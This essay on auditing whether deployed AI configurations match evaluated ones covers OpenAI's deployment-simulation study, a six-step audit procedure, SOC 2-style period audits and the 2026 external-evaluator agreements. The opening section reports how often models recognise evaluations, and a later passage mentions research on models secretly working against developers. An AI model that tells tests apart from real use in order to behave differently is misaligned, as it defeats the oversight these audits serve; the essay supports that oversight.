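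The simulation largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April, more than two weeks after the measurement period ended but before the researchers looked at the results. They afterwards corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse compared with the alternatives. This is fairly careful practice, but everyone involved worked for OpenAI, and outsiders don't have the conversations needed to repeat the count.

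The results also exclude API and Codex traffic, customers on the Enterprise plan, and conversations with attached files. A separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff suggests that the method could work for agents. The researchers had another model imitate the tools, since an unreleased agent might do damage with real ones. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

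Auditors without a provider's logs can use a less accurate version of the method. Replacing recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Auditors can't learn much about very rare failures from any version, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

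### An audit of the match

An auditor who wants to know whether evaluated and deployed configurations match could combine several of the methods that Brundage's group lists, such as sampling logs and repeating evaluations, with ordinary checks on who can change a system. The audit might go as follows:

1. Establish exactly what the evaluators tested, ideally from a disclosure record made at the time.
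2. Inspect the configuration store, the database from which the servers load their prompts, filters and routing rules, and compare it with the change log. Every difference from the tested configuration should have an entry with a date and the name of the person who approved it.
3. Draw a random sample of production requests from the provider's logs. The auditor chooses the sample and compares the total number of entries with an independent count, such as billing records, in case some requests are missing.
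4. Match the settings recorded for each request to the evaluated ones. These include the hashes of the weights and prompt, the effort level, the filter version and the type of server.
5. Rerun some of the requests on the evaluated configuration, using a method such as DiFR that allows for rounding differences. This tests whether the recorded settings are true.
6. Ask an employee who lacks permission to attempt a harmless change, such as adding a space to the system prompt. The system should block the attempt and alert someone.

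Even a small sample can catch a fault that averages would hide. When Anthropic's routing bug began in August 2025, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A random sample of 299 requests would have had a 91% chance of including at least one affected request (1 − 0.992²⁹⁹), and a record of the server type would have exposed the error. The auditor should also sample separately from each product, plan and platform, since a change may reach only some customers.

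An auditor can match settings without anyone reading private conversations, because the check needs only the hashes and numbers. Rerunning requests requires access to the conversations themselves, so the auditor could use ones whose users have consented, or send requests from its own accounts.

The caching bug in Claude Code shows where the procedure could fail. The bug removed old reasoning from the history before the request reached Anthropic's servers. If an auditor had rerun a request from the server logs, the settings would have matched, and so would the answer, because the recorded input was already missing the reasoning. To find the bug, the auditor would have had to leave a session in the public version of Claude Code idle for an hour, resume it, and compare what the program sent with what it should have sent.

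The sixth step tests for the kind of failure behind Grok's altered prompts in 2025. Providers usually keep a fast route for emergencies that skips some approvals, so the auditor should also check who has used it and whether anyone reviewed those changes afterwards. If all staff can use the emergency route, the company's controls are weak even if the ordinary route blocks every unapproved change.

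### One day or a whole period

Auditors in other fields distinguish a check on one day from a check over a period. A company's balance sheet shows what it owned and owed on, say, 31 December, while its income statement covers the whole year. A company could look healthy on the last day of the year by delaying a payment until January, so financial auditors also examine transactions from before and after that date.

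Security audits make the same distinction more explicitly. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on how a company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report covers whether those controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every configuration change. For a Type 1 report, the auditor confirms that the rule exists and the software is set up to enforce it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 of the year's 200 changes and look for both approvals on each.

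An audit that samples requests from a whole period can find a brief change that an inspection on a single day would probably miss. Anthropic's length limit was in Claude Code's system prompt from 16 to 20 April 2026. An auditor who inspected the prompt on one randomly chosen day from April to June would have had about a 4% chance of seeing it. If use was spread evenly, an auditor who drew 299 Claude Code requests at random from the same three months would have expected about 13 with the altered prompt.

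Even frequent retesting can miss short-lived changes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a new service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC. The service combines SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents and repeats tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch a lasting decline but would probably miss a change that lasted four days, although records covering the whole quarter would still contain it.

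A check over a period covers only the past, so a customer can't learn what happened in July from a report on January to June that appears in August. An audit of controls also doesn't show that the model is safe. If the provider approved a harmful change through the proper channels, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the auditor would find every record in order.

Ernst & Young's report on Apple's Private Cloud Compute covered a year of server controls and shows that such audits are possible for AI systems. But it concerned privacy and security, and didn't compare the model in use with an evaluation of it.

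### Where practice stands in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agree to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, but the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. An audit could therefore satisfy the accord without comparing the tested configuration with the deployed one.

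Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. Under the accord, a firm that helped design a company's controls could also judge them.

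State law will add some obligations. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and California's law provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry could partly resolve Desai's question about qualifications if it has strict entry requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. Anthropic offers them access comparable to an employee's, including to observe training and examine how it builds and deploys models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

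METR has no such joint business and received employee-level access at Anthropic in October, but with a team of only six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI company because reading its internal reports alone would take up most of their time. Random sampling would let a small team check whether the configurations in use match those evaluated, but it wouldn't reduce the rest of the team's reading.

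Confidentiality remains a problem even with deep access. On 5 November METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR noted that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. A finding that deployed and tested configurations match would be easier to publish, because it need not reveal what either contains.

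OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI describes the initial focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none of the four is assigned to check that customers get the configuration OpenAI evaluated. The closest to such a check is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

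Apollo, at least, has better publication terms than METR had in June. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

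The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff, and their projects are short. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an audit of configuration changes would do.

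Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak co-wrote the deployment simulation study. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, an auditor at OpenAI may find it harder to learn about a change that was never logged.
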